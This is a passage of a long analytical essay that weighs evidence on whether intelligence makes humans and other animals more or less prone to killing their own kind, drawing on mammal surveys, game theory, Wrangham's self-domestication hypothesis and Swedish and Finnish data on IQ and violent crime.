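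Changes within a single population are even better evidence, because its genes hardly change in a few generations. Killings among the !Kung and the Andaman Islanders fell as outside authorities took control, and Ecuador had a record number of murders in 2025. In *Lethal violence deep in the human lineage*, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2016) thinks genes probably could not have changed quickly enough to cause the longer-term changes either. Violence caused about 2% of deaths in Palaeolithic samples and as many as 15 to 30% in samples from 3,000 to 500 years ago, before the share fell again.

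| Populations compared | Higher killing rate divided by lower |
|---|---|
| Eastern and western chimpanzees, per community | 16 |
| Eastern chimpanzees and bonobos, per community | 30 |
| Most and least violent of the eight forager societies | 50 |
| Countries with the highest and lowest homicide rates | more than 50 |
| Chimpanzees and the world's people in 2004–2021 | 18 |

Intelligence is supposed to explain the last ratio, but three of the other four are larger, even though intelligence barely varies in those cases. The ratios are only roughly comparable, because two of them compare the most violent society with the least violent one, and extremes differ more than averages do. But they still show that causes other than intelligence can produce an 18-fold difference.

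Comparing countries' average IQ scores with their homicide rates would not help much. Scores depend on schooling, health and practice with tests, all of which tend to be worse in poor and violent countries. Violence can also lower scores by closing schools. And average scores change too slowly to explain a homicide rate that doubles in a few years.

A better defense of the restraint view is that only a highly intelligent species could have invented courts and police. If we exclude the effect of law as a rival explanation, we may also exclude the way intelligence reduces killing. This objection is fair, but it weakens the original claim, because foragers had the same brains without those institutions and killed about as often as chimpanzees do. On this account, intelligence makes peace possible but isn't enough to bring it about.

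### Killing across mammals

Data from many species should make it possible to separate intelligence from other causes. *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016), the largest survey of killing within species, covers more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species, about a fifth of all mammal species. For each species, it gives the percentage of deaths caused by other members of the species. The average was 0.3%, and almost 40% of the species had at least one such death on record.

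Gómez and colleagues then estimated what percentage to expect for humans from their place in the mammals' family tree.

1. They measured how similar related species are, on a scale called lambda. At 0, relatives are no more alike than any other species, and at 1 they are as alike as they would be if the trait had drifted at random since their lineages separated. Lambda was 0.60, so relatives do resemble each other, but there is room for large differences.
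2. They left modern humans out and estimated the value at the point where the human branch begins, giving close relatives more weight.
3. They repeated the estimate with different family trees, with and without Neanderthals, and with and without information on territory and group living.

The prediction for humans was 2% of all deaths. The same approach gave 2.3% for ancestors near the origin of the primates and 1.8% for the ancestor of the apes. The ancestral figures are estimates for extinct animals, not averages for living ones. Live Science's *Primates, Including Humans, Are the Most Violent Animals* obscured this distinction by reporting that primates kill their own kind nearly six times as often as the average mammal.

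Killing was more common in species that live in groups than in solitary ones, and in territorial species than in non-territorial ones. Humans are both social and territorial, but including these traits raised the prediction for humans only from 1.9% to 2.1%.

The researchers' prediction did not include intelligence as a variable. If their estimates are right, brains roughly tripled in size between the ape ancestor and modern humans while the share of violent deaths stayed near 2%. That would be some evidence against both the claim that intelligence makes violence worse and the claim that it creates restraint.

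However, the prediction is much less certain than its margin of error suggests. The researchers give it as 2.0% plus or minus 0.02, but that margin measures how much the average varied between their calculations, not how far a real species may be from its predicted value. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for example, have very different killing rates even though they are as closely related as two species in this comparison can be.

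Gómez and colleagues also found that prehistoric human remains matched the prediction. But many killings leave no mark on the skeleton, and after correcting for this, Thomson and Halstead estimate that killings caused 3.4% of deaths among people before farming. Gómez and colleagues reply that they found no undercount in periods for which they had both skeletons and official statistics.

#### An error about modern homicide

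Pagel compares a yearly homicide rate with a predicted share of deaths, which exaggerates the difference between them. Pagel writes that homicide rates in modern societies, at less than 10 per 100,000 people a year or 0.01%, are about 200 times lower than the predicted 2% of deaths. If 800 of every 100,000 people die each year, 10 homicides make up 1.25% of deaths, which is 1.6 times lower than the prediction. At the 2024 world homicide rate of 5.1 per 100,000, the share would be about 0.6%, or roughly a third of the prediction.

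*How Human Violence Stacks Up Against Other Killer Animals* (Engelhaupt, 2016) repeats the error by listing a homicide rate of 0.01% alongside shares of deaths, such as 12% for the medieval period and 1.33% for the last century.

#### What the survey counts

The most damaging criticism is that the survey combines different kinds of killing. Wrangham told Engelhaupt that infanticide is the most common form among chimpanzees and other primates that kill each other, whereas humans frequently kill adults. He therefore considers humans exceptional, even if their total is what one would expect of a primate. Majolo and colleagues also object to combining infant and adult killings, because the two have different functions and carry different risks for the attacker. The survey also counts some deaths from accidental injury and abandonment by the mother, which most people would not call killings.

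Missing records are another problem. A species with no recorded killings may be peaceful, or nobody may have watched it closely enough. The biologist Richard Connor points out that a dolphin can swim away from a fight apparently unhurt and then die of internal bleeding. Gómez and colleagues found that the number of animals sampled per species did not affect the results, and they repeated the analysis with only the 645 species that had more than 50 observations. These checks address small samples, but they don't correct for deaths that observers rarely see across whole groups of animals, such as whales or bats.

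The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes objects in *The Origin of Human Lethal Violence* (2016) that the kinds of data differ too much between species, especially the fossil and archaeological data for humans. He also objects that the survey presents hamsters and horses as peaceful, but this objection is weaker because the survey calls them "seemingly peaceful" to point out that they sometimes kill each other too.

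Ferguson accepts that humans have long killed each other, but denies that the 2% is evidence of an inborn tendency to kill. In a comment that Horgan published as *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Ferguson argues that being able to kill is different from being inclined to, and that the ability depends more on circumstances. He also points to *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a possible human ancestor from about 4.4 million years ago. Its males were only slightly larger than its females and lacked the teeth that male primates use against each other. If it was an ancestor, violence may have fallen and risen again between the ancestral ape and modern humans, instead of staying near 2%.

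### Brain size and the problem of related species

A graph of brain size against killing for all 1,024 mammal species might show a strong link, because primates have large brains for their bodies and kill each other fairly often, while rabbits and bats have smaller brains and rarely kill each other. But if primates inherited both traits from one early ancestor, those hundreds of species would be evidence of only a few evolutionary changes. Any other trait of that ancestor would fit the pattern just as well. Comparing humans with chimpanzees has the same problem.

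To avoid this, researchers use the family tree to look for repeated changes. If brains grew larger in 30 separate lineages, for example, they would check whether killing usually became more common in those lineages than in their closest relatives. No one seems to have published such a test for brain size and killing, although researchers have tested related questions.

Cowl and Shultz (2017), in *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*, studied conflict in 45 populations of 23 primate species. Species with larger brains had more conflict per group, but not per pair of animals. Group size could explain this. A group of 10 contains 45 pairs and a group of 40 contains 780, so the larger group would have almost nine times as many fights even if each pair fought half as often. Mild aggression is also a poor guide to killing, so the result would be weak evidence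 about lethal violence even if group size didn't explain it.

Majolo and colleagues suggest that mentally demanding skills, such as cooperating and planning an ambush, help animals kill adults. But *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates* (2014) found no evolutionary link between cognition and how often males form coalitions in 86 groups from 38 species. Most coalitions don't kill, so planned raids might still require more intelligence than ordinary coalitions do.

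Relatedness among males may also matter. Gilbert, Howlett and Opie, in *Intergroup violence in the Pan-Homo last common ancestor*, reconstructed the evolution of lethal violence in apes and concluded that low relatedness among males limited violence between groups in the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos.

Some of the best evidence that killing adults doesn't require an ape's intelligence comes from wolves, lions and spotted hyenas, which are on Wrangham's short list of other animals that often kill adults of their own species. These carnivores are only distantly related to apes, so they probably evolved the habit separately. Like chimpanzees, they live in groups and defend territories.

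## How intelligence could lead to killing or to restraint

Comparing species has not isolated the effect of intelligence, because species differ in too many other ways. Another approach is to describe how intelligence would make a creature kill or hold back, and check the evidence for each step.

### Overcoming an aversion to killing

In a 2007 paper in *American Anthropologist*, Paul Roscoe argues that intelligence leads to killing. In his view, people and chimpanzees are averse to killing their own kind, but intelligence lets them foresee when killing would benefit them and override the aversion.

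UMaine reports that he was trying to explain how people kill so efficiently if they are averse to killing, and how the aversion has survived if they kill. Intelligence could explain both. Reluctance to kill is useful to an animal that lives among relatives and partners. If a clever animal can override its reluctance on the few occasions when killing benefits it, natural selection would not favor losing the reluctance.

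Roscoe developed the idea during a long study of tribal warfare in New Guinea, where he spent eighteen months in the early 1980s. Much of the evidence for an aversion to killing comes from people's efforts to overcome it. Warriors in many societies prepare for battle with dances or drugs, armies drill recruits until shooting at a human shape becomes routine, and propaganda describes the enemy as vermin. But battle is also dangerous, so some of this preparation may be meant to overcome the fear of dying. The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall famously claimed that at most a quarter of infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a given battle. Fear of dying could also explain such behavior, and historians have found no records to support his figure.

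The evidence of an aversion to killing is weaker for chimpanzees. They sometimes attack a neighbour for 20 minutes and leave him alive, but this may be because a large ape is hard to kill with hands and teeth. They also attack mainly when they greatly outnumber the victim, as we would expect if fear of injury restrained them.

There is better evidence that killing can bring benefits. The Ngogo chimpanzees had more surviving infants after they took their neighbours' land, though nobody has shown that they foresaw this.

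Roscoe was arguing against the idea that evolution gave humans and chimpanzees a drive to kill, whereas Wrangham had provisionally concluded that natural selection favoured a tendency to hunt and kill in both. They disagree less than this suggests, because in *The evolutionary anthropology of war*, Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham trace war to several evolved tendencies, such as hostility to strangers and self-sacrifice for one's own group, rather than to a single instinct. The remaining dispute is whether killers have to work out for themselves that killing will benefit them, or whether evolution has already made them ready to kill when the risk to them is low.

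Wolves, lions and spotted hyenas are a problem for Roscoe's argument, because they are much less intelligent than apes but often kill adults of their own species. He could reply that they never had an aversion to such killing. The similar killing rates of human foragers and chimpanzees are harder to explain. If intelligence overcomes the aversion, foragers should kill more than chimpanzees do, unless something else restrains them.

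### Plans, weapons and reasons to kill

Intelligence also makes killing easier for someone who is already willing. Even Ferguson, who rejects the idea that chimpanzees evolved to kill outsiders, writes that their patrols and attacks show "a high degree of intelligent cooperation". People can plan much further ahead than chimpanzees. For example, they can recruit allies from another village, wait for a moonless night and agree on a story to tell afterwards.

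Weapons remove the need for a gang, since one person with a spear can kill a sleeping man. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, notes that people at Schöningen, in Germany, had spears balanced for throwing at least 400,000 years ago. Weapons make an attack deadlier, but they don't necessarily raise the killing rate, because the victim's relatives are armed too and the risk of revenge may deter attackers.

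Language also gives people reasons to kill that no chimpanzee could have, such as heresy or witchcraft. Pinker suspects that killings in pursuit of justice, religion or utopia would outnumber those done for gain. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he cites a list of the 100 worst mass killings in history, of which 13 are attributed to religions (47 million deaths) and six to communism (67 million deaths).

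Such totals are only rough evidence about motives, since a ruler who wants land may use a doctrine to justify taking it. They also leave out the killings that ideas have prevented. Language allows people to argue against a holy war as well as to declare one.

### When looking ahead makes peace pay

The argument that intelligence leads to restraint usually starts with game theory. In a simple example, two neighbouring bands each decide every year whether to raid the other. The table shows what one band gains in a year, in arbitrary units.

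| | The neighbours keep the peace | The neighbours raid |
|---|---|---|
| The band keeps the peace | 3 | 0 |
| The band raids | 5 | 1 |

If the bands will never meet again, each does better by raiding, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the peace, and 1 instead of 0 if the other raids. So both raid and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by keeping the peace, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma.

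Repeated meetings can change the result. Let *d* be the weight a band gives to next year's gain compared with this year's. A low *d* means that the band is impatient or doubts that it will meet these neighbours again. Suppose each band keeps the peace until the other raids, and then raids every year from then on. The band compares two totals:

keep the peace: 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *d*)

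raid now: 5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

Here *d* is the weight a band gives the next year relative to this one. With *d* = 0.9, peace is worth 30 and raiding 14. With *d* = 0.3, peace is worth about 4.3 and raiding 5.4. The two are equal at *d* = 0.5, so bands with a *d* above 0.5 can keep the peace without a government and without caring about each other.

Under the threat of endless raiding, one misunderstanding would start a permanent feud. Tit-for-tat, a program from Axelrod's tournaments, is more forgiving because it copies only the other side's last move. But it is easier to exploit. A band facing it could raid every second year and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which beats steady peace unless *d* is at least two-thirds.

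For intelligence to create restraint in this way, cleverer creatures must care more about the future or be better at controlling their impulses. Wrangham reports that primate species with larger brains are better at holding back an immediate response. Experiments in which people play such games can test whether the same is true of cleverer people. People also have reputation, contracts and laws, which can give them a reason for restraint even toward those they will never meet again.

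Foresight doesn't always bring peace, though. If the neighbours raid every year regardless, a band that holds back earns 0 instead of 1, so two clever and patient bands can keep raiding each other. Patience also does little to prevent raids on strangers. If a band gives next year a weight of 0.9 but has only a 50% chance of meeting the same neighbours again, its *d* is 0.45 and it will raid.

Two sides are more likely to raid each other if they know exactly when their dealings will end. In the last year, neither has a reason to hold back, so both raid. That leaves no reason to hold back in the year before, and so on back to the start. Sides that can't reason that far might do better.

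The model also assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. Suppose a surprise raid has a chance *q* of destroying the neighbours, after which the raiders collect 5 every year. If it fails, both sides raid each other from then on, as before. Peace now pays only if

*d* × (1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5

With a 20% chance of destroying the neighbours, *d* must be at least 0.625. With a 50% chance, no amount of patience is enough. Intelligence can raise *d* through foresight and *q* through better plans and weapons, so it can make peace more attractive in one situation and a massacre more attractive in another.

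### Pinker's argument from better reasoning

Bands can keep the peace because they benefit from it, without caring about each other. Pinker thinks reasoning can take people further than this self-interested peace. He concedes that people can use reason to plan a war as easily as a peace, so he adds two conditions. The people reasoning must care about their own well-being, and they must live among others who can affect it and can follow an argument.

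Under those conditions, someone who gives a neighbour a reason not to hurt him has also given a reason not to hurt the neighbour, because the logic is the same whoever is speaking. Reasoning also removes some excuses for violence, such as the belief that gods demand sacrifices or that a minority is poisoning the wells. Pinker argues that as people become more used to abstract thought, they apply the same rule to foreigners, to other races and eventually to animals.

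Pinker cites the Flynn effect, the steady rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, as evidence that people have become better at such thought. By his account, an average teenager today would have scored 130 in 1910. The gains were concentrated in abstract reasoning, such as seeing what two things have in common, rather than in vocabulary, arithmetic or general knowledge. He attributes them to longer schooling and to work and leisure that involve more symbols.

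According to Big Think, Pinker connects the scores with morality by pointing to the "moral stupidity" of earlier generations. Theodore Roosevelt, for example, wrote that he wouldn't go so far as to say that the only good Indians were dead ones, but that he believed it of nine out of ten. Pinker also reports that societies with more education have fewer civil wars, other things being equal.

Pinker calls the possible link a "moral Flynn effect" and says only that the idea is not crazy. Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* treats the link as real. On this view, people who have learned to group dogs and rabbits as mammals also find it easier to group different races as people.

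The rise in test scores doesn't match the decline in violence well. By Pinker's own figures, European homicide rates fell from about 40 per 100,000 in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth, and most of that fall came before anyone took an IQ test. He notes that violent crime went up in the 1960s and down in the 1990s, while test scores rose throughout. The two world wars also happened while scores were rising. Pinker suggests that three men, Hitler, Stalin and Mao, were responsible for most of the twentieth century's deaths from war and genocide. If so, better reasoning among ordinary citizens did little to stop them.

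Another objection is that other influences may explain some of what is credited to reason. Jervis (2011), in *Pinker the Prophet*, credits religion with a part in many antiwar and human-rights movements. Pinker replies that Christianity tolerated slavery for more than 1,500 years, and that agitation against it took off only with John Locke and other philosophers. But Locke, one of the ablest reasoners of his age, still profited from slavery through his shares in a company that traded in slaves.

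Locke's case also shows a weakness in the argument. Arguing that others should not hurt me commits me to the same rule, but only if I need to make that argument. A slave owner with guns and a police force doesn't need to persuade his slaves of anything. Pinker's second condition fails whenever one side is too weak to matter, and he admits he is puzzled that people took thousands of years to see that slavery was wrong.

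Pinker's argument, like Hall's, is about what culture does for human minds. Even if he is right, that is no reason to expect a species with bigger brains to be gentler.

### Wrangham's execution hypothesis

Wrangham argues that intelligence made people both gentler and more dangerous. He builds on Boehm's idea that early humans killed the bullies in their own groups, and adds that they needed language to do it.

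1. Our ancestors lived under alpha males, who won their position by fighting and fathered more than their share of the children.
2. By about 300,000 years ago, language had become good enough for weaker males to agree in secret to kill a bully.
3. They could take him by surprise, at little risk to themselves.
4. Over thousands of generations, men with violent tempers left fewer descendants, so reactive aggression declined.
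5. The killers themselves used proactive aggression, which nobody was punishing in the same way, so it stayed high.

The starting point is plausible, because most primate species that live in groups with several males and females have such an alpha male. There is also good evidence that recent foragers executed bullies. Anthropologists have recorded capital punishment among mobile hunter-gatherers on every continent, and bullies are common victims. The two dangerous !Kung men whom other !Kung killed fit this pattern.

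The group usually chooses one man in advance, often a relative of the victim, to carry out an ambush. According to Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, the group's agreement matters as much as the weapon. Someone who kills without that agreement looks like a danger to the group and may be killed next.

#### Why chimpanzees have not done the same

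Chimpanzees also gang up on members of their own community, so the hypothesis has to explain why they still have bullies. Wrangham examined Boehm's collection of 13 severe attacks on adult males, seven of them fatal. In the five cases where observers saw the start, the victim had usually walked up to his attackers. In some, several minutes passed before the attack began. When chimpanzees raid their neighbours, by contrast, they search for victims, stalk them and attack at once.

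The death of Pimu, the alpha male of a community at Mahale, shows how unplanned such an attack can be. Pimu was grooming a rival, Primus, when he bit Primus on the hand for no obvious reason. Primus bit back, and two other males tried to separate them. Nine minutes after the fight began, when Primus had left and Pimu was already wounded, four males arrived and attacked Pimu. The attack continued on and off for more than two hours. Pimu died, and Alofu, who had led the attack, became the new alpha male.

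Killing Pimu replaced one dominant male with another, which is typical. Alpha males were among the attackers in at least six of the thirteen cases and were victims in only three. The sample is small, and three of the cases are known only from their aftermath, but the evidence does not support the idea that chimpanzees single out bullies for execution.

Wrangham's explanation is that chimpanzees can't tell each other whom they want to kill. They don't need to when they raid another community, because any outsider will do and everyone knows who is on which side. To kill within their own community, they would have to agree on a victim and be sure of their allies, which takes language.

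#### Could executions have changed human nature?

Killing bullies could have reduced reactive aggression without reducing proactive aggression only if the two can evolve separately. Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette that they involve the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them, and that breeders can produce rats with more proactive and less reactive aggression. Some psychologists doubt that the two kinds are distinct in people. *The longitudinal relationship between executive dysfunction and reactive and proactive aggression*, a study of adolescents, found that impulsivity predicted reactive aggression more strongly than proactive aggression, which suggests that the two kinds overlap but have partly different causes.

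Nobody knows how often early humans executed each other, but we can estimate how often they would have needed to. Suppose violent men had 10% more children than other men unless someone killed them first. To cancel this advantage, executions would have had to remove about 9% of violent men before they had children:

1.10 × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 1.00

If one man in ten was violent, the necessary killings would amount to about 0.45% of all people. This is well below the 3.7% of deaths caused by violence among recent foragers, so the necessary rate is not absurd. It would be higher if being violent gave men a greater advantage, or if most of the men killed had already fathered children.

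Wrangham estimates that selection has been at work for at least 12,000 generations. If violent men averaged just 0.1% fewer children than others, and their sons always took after them, they would fall from half of all men to fewer than one in 100,000 in that time. Temperament isn't inherited that reliably, but even weak selection had plenty of time to matter.

### Did humans domesticate themselves?

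Wrangham uses "self-domestication" to mean a species evolving to be less reactively aggressive without another species breeding it for tameness. His main evidence is that modern humans differ from earlier humans in some of the ways that dogs differ from wolves.

The evidence linking tameness to anatomy comes largely from an experiment on silver foxes that Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues began in Novosibirsk in 1959. They put a gloved hand into each young fox's cage to see how it reacted, and in each generation they bred from the tamest 10% or so. Within several generations the foxes were seeking human contact. They had also developed floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and patches of different colour, which nobody had selected for.

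Archaeologists recognise early domestic animals by their lighter bodies, shorter faces with smaller teeth, smaller differences between the sexes, and smaller brains. Modern humans show all four changes, although their brains began to shrink only within about the last 30,000 years. The oldest known fossils of our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have shorter faces and smaller teeth than their ancestors did.

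There is some genetic evidence too. According to one theory, tame animals have fewer or slower neural crest cells. These embryonic cells help form the face, skin pigment and the glands that produce stress hormones, so a single change could affect all three. Geneticists have found that modern humans and Neanderthals differ in genes that control these cells, in the direction the theory predicts.

#### Objections to the evidence

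The weakest step in this argument is the inference from a short face to a mild temper. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, point out that no single trait of the supposed domestication syndrome appears in every domestic species. Belyaev's foxes came from farms that had already bred them for about 50 years, so they weren't wild when his experiment began. The most serious problem is that a line of foxes bred to be *more* fearful and aggressive also developed white spots and altered stress hormones. Some of the traits may therefore result from strong selection on temperament in either direction.

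Researchers also disagree about whether the neural crest explains domestic traits. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial* acknowledges this disagreement, although it relies on the self-domestication hypothesis itself.

Roughly 5% of Neanderthal skulls show injuries, about the same share as among early modern human skulls. These similar rates give no sign that modern humans fought less, but they aren't strong evidence against the idea either, because many injuries may have come from hunting and modern humans' lighter skulls may have broken more easily.

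The timing of language is another difficulty. Scholars date its origin anywhere from the beginnings of the genus *Homo*, more than two million years ago, to 50,000 years ago. In *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, McCall (2025) notes that Neanderthals had brains nearly the same size as ours and made beads, and that many researchers think they could speak. If they had language, they should also have been able to plot against their bullies, yet their faces stayed heavy. Wrangham has to assume that their language was less sophisticated, and he admits that nobody has explained why ours would have advanced further before self-domestication began.

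McCall also objects that human faces continued to become more lightly built until quite recently, long after language appeared. This objection is weaker, because executions continued too. His own explanation involves population density. In his data on recent hunter-gatherers, density has the strongest influence on mating systems, and so on how much men compete for women. Wrangham had already pointed out that genetic evidence suggests the human population was shrinking between 200,000 and about 50,000 years ago, which is a problem for explanations of this kind.

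#### Other ways to become less aggressive

Wrangham's best argument against most rival explanations is that they leave out what would stop a determined bully. He could force himself on women who preferred gentle men and take meat from hunters who refused to work with him. Better self-control wouldn't be enough either, because an alpha male with excellent self-control would still gain by attacking challengers. Weapons could have stopped bullies, but Neanderthals and earlier humans seem to have had deadly weapons too.

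The argument shows that some coalition had to restrain violent males, but not that it had to kill them. Female bonobos work together to restrain males with few deaths and without language, and people might have driven bullies out of the group. Wrangham replies that nobody has shown that exile works without the threat of execution, and that killing may be safer for the group because an exiled man could come back for revenge.

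Shilton and colleagues reject the comparison with domestic animals. Human brains grew during most of our evolution, whereas domestication usually shrinks animals' brains. They think humans evolved flexible control of their emotions, at first through gesture, imitation and music and later through language. In their view, people can suppress or summon anger depending on the situation and what their society expects, rather than simply being tamer.

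Their account explains differences between societies more easily than Wrangham's, because people with the same genes can be placid in one country and quick to fight in another. It is less clear why this flexibility would have made faces shorter. Both accounts could be partly right, because groups that killed men who couldn't control their tempers would have been selecting for emotional control.

### Few fights, many wars

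If reactive aggression fell and proactive aggression didn't, we would expect people to fight much less often than chimpanzees do, but still to kill when they had planned it and felt safe. That is roughly what we see. It would also solve what Wrangham calls the execution paradox, the puzzle of how killing people could make a species less aggressive, because calm executioners killed mostly hot-tempered people.

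War draws on the same abilities as an execution. A group agrees on a target, makes a plan and attacks when the other side is weak. Most soldiers have never met the people they kill and have no personal quarrel with them. Wrangham thinks planned killing is typically more common in war than impulsive killing.

A mild temper may even help an army. Once a coalition could kill any member of the group, he argues, it could punish thieves, cheats and nonconformists as well as bullies, and selection would have favoured people who followed the group's rules. Thousands of such people can march together, share food and obey orders without fighting each other, which the same number of chimpanzees could not do.

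Societies that fight more wars also tend to have more violence between individuals, which we wouldn't expect if the two kinds of aggression were completely separate. But people in these societies have much the same inherited temperament, and living with war may teach them to settle private quarrels by force as well. At most, the hypothesis explains what humans are capable of, not why one century is more violent than another or why Jamaica has more murders than Singapore.

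### How to tell the mechanisms apart

All these mechanisms can explain why intelligent creatures sometimes kill and sometimes don't, so the useful evidence is where their predictions differ.

| Mechanism | What it predicts that the others do not | How well this fits so far |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding an aversion | Killers are reluctant even when the victim can't hurt them | Hard to separate from fear, especially in chimpanzees |
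| Plans and weapons | Attacks become deadlier even if they don't become more frequent | Fits the contrast between human and chimpanzee attacks |
| Ideas that justify killing | People kill others who own nothing they want and pose no threat | Fits witch-hunts, though motives are often mixed |
| Repeated dealings | Peace depends on expecting to meet again, and breaks down when one side can destroy the other | Fits the Andaman bands, which made peace with their neighbours but could fight other societies permanently |
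| Better reasoning | Concern spreads to those who can't retaliate, such as slaves and animals | Fits the abolition of slavery, but the timing of the rise in test scores is poor |
| Execution of bullies | Inherited reactive aggression fell in modern humans but not in Neanderthals, while proactive aggression stayed high | Some anatomical and genetic support, but a disputed link to temperament |
| Emotional control | Both kinds of aggression rise and fall with a society's rules | Fits large differences between societies |

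How people treat those too weak to retaliate is a particularly good test of why they show restraint. Kant's intelligent devils would keep the peace with a strong neighbour but enslave a weak one. If people free slaves they could safely keep, self-interest in repeated dealings doesn't explain it, but something like Pinker's widening concern might.

Better evidence about Neanderthals would help most in testing the execution hypothesis. Evidence that their language was as sophisticated as ours would seriously weaken the hypothesis, because it would mean they could have planned executions and yet show no signs of domestication.

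## Whether more intelligent people harm others less

If foresight and self-control restrain people, those with more of them should do less harm. Individuals are also easier to compare than species, because people in one country share a language, laws, weapons and hospitals.

The writer William Hertling credits a mathematician friend, Chris Robson, with an everyday argument that intelligent people are less dangerous. If you see a thuggish-looking stranger walking towards you late at night, you never hope he is unintelligent, because the more intelligent he is, the less likely he is to be a threat.

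The argument depends on not knowing what the stranger wants. If you knew he had spent a week planning to kill you, you would hope he was stupid, because a stupid man is more likely to fail. So even if intelligent people are less often dangerous, an intelligent person who means harm may be more dangerous than anyone else.

### Violent convictions in Sweden

The best evidence on how often intelligent people are dangerous comes from Sweden. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked the intelligence test scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 to court records from 1973 to 2009. Nearly every Swedish man took the test at about 18 because military service was compulsory. It measured general ability on a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so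 two points equal about 15 IQ points.

Violent crime here includes homicide, assault, robbery, arson and threats, but not sexual offences. Among the brothers in the study, men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 on the intelligence score, and men with at least one averaged 3.8. Men convicted of homicide averaged 3.6, so convicted killers were no more intelligent, on average, than other violent offenders.

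Frisell and colleagues described the relationship with a probit model. It assumes that each man has a hidden tendency towards violent crime, that these tendencies follow a bell curve, and that men above a certain threshold are convicted. The coefficient is the difference in tendency, in standard deviations, that goes with one extra point on the test. It was −0.19 when the researchers compared men in general and −0.10 when they compared full brothers.

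To see what these coefficients mean, take a man with a 6.6% risk of a violent conviction, the average for the full brothers in the study. On a standard bell curve, 6.6% of the area lies below −1.506. For a man who scores two points higher, the model gives

men in general: −1.506 − (2 × 0.19) = −1.886, a risk of 3.0%

between brothers: −1.506 − (2 × 0.10) = −1.706, a risk of 4.4%

Out of 1,000 men at the starting risk, 66 would get a violent conviction. Out of 1,000 who scored two points higher, 30 would get one by the general comparison and 44 by the comparison between brothers. Out of 1,000 who scored two points lower, the numbers would be 130 and 96, so roughly nine in ten of even those men would never have a violent conviction.

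Other influences can outweigh the test score. Half-brothers in the study scored half a point lower than full brothers on average. That gap should raise their risk from 6.6% to 7.9% according to the general coefficient, but their actual risk was 14.1%.

### What comparing brothers removes

A boy's family can affect both his test score and his chance of a conviction. Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, growing up with a single mother, and town size, but the coefficient only changed from −0.19 to −0.18. These measures are crude and miss things like neglect or harsh parenting. Full brothers who grow up together have the same parents and usually the same home and neighbourhood, so whatever they share can't explain why one of them scores higher and isn't convicted.

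| Brothers compared | Coefficient for men in general | Coefficient between brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 |

The coefficient is smaller between brothers who have more in common, which suggests that family background explains part of the link. But some of the drop comes from errors in the test. Brothers tend to have similar ability, so a bad night's sleep or a lucky guess accounts for more of the difference between their scores than it would between two strangers. If the test was 80 to 90% reliable, these errors alone would shrink the coefficient for full brothers to between −0.14 and −0.17. The actual coefficient was even closer to zero. Compared with that range, about 60 to 70% of the link remains after accounting for what brothers share.

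We can't assume the rest is the effect of intelligence. Full brothers share only about half the genes that vary between people, and impulsivity is about as heritable as intelligence. A man who inherited more self-control than his brother might concentrate better on a test and also get into fewer fights. An illness or head injury may also affect only one brother. Comparing brothers can even make such problems worse, because only pairs with different scores are informative, and something must have made their scores differ.

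Some of the men may also have been violent before they took the test. Swedish courts can convict people from the age of 15, three years before the test, and a boy who was already violent may have scored badly because he had missed school.

Two earlier studies of siblings found no significant link between intelligence and bad behaviour within families. One, from 1936, compared 105 delinquents with their siblings, and the other looked at 411 thirteen-year-old twins in London. Both were probably too small to detect a link as weak as the one found in Sweden.

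#### Scoring higher than other people

The Swedish result is also hard to apply to the question of whether intelligence makes a species less violent, because the army rescaled the scores every year to keep the average the same. A man's score therefore measures only how he did compared with others his age.

Two explanations fit the Swedish finding that men with higher scores get into less trouble. One is that they stay out of trouble mainly because they get better jobs than their neighbours. In that case, violence might not fall at all if everyone became more intelligent, because there would still be the same number of bad jobs. The other is that higher scores reflect foresight, in which case violence would fall as everyone improved. Only the second explanation supports the idea that a more intelligent species would be gentler.

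### Offenders who escape conviction

Cleverer offenders may be better at avoiding conviction. Frisell and colleagues think this probably explains part of the link, because less able offenders are easier to identify and do worse under questioning. For this to explain the whole difference between brothers, a man who scores two points higher would have to be about a third less likely to be convicted for the same behaviour (4.4 ÷ 6.6 = 0.67). That is conceivable for crimes such as assault, which victims often don't report.

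Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people what they have done. Stewart-Williams's *Smarter People Are Less Violent* describes Louis Jacob and colleagues' study of nearly 7,000 adults in the United Kingdom. Of those with a verbal IQ between 70 and 79, 16.3% said they had been in a fight or deliberately hit someone in the past five years, compared with 2.9% of those with an IQ between 120 and 129. The link remained after the researchers accounted for childhood adversity, drug and alcohol use, and mental health.

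Some of the difference between high and low scorers is probably real, at least for fighting and hitting. People may lie in surveys too, and the most intelligent people may be the most careful about how they come across. But if the low scorers answered honestly and the two groups were equally violent, more than 80% of the violent high scorers would have had to deny their violence.

The link may weaken among the most intelligent people. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) examined the criminal records, from ages 15 to 21, of more than 20,000 Finnish men born in 1987. Stewart-Williams reports in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* that offending fell almost in a straight line as intelligence scores rose, but levelled off or rose slightly at the top. The men with the lowest scores also committed slightly less crime than those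 just above them.

### Recent reviews and genetic studies

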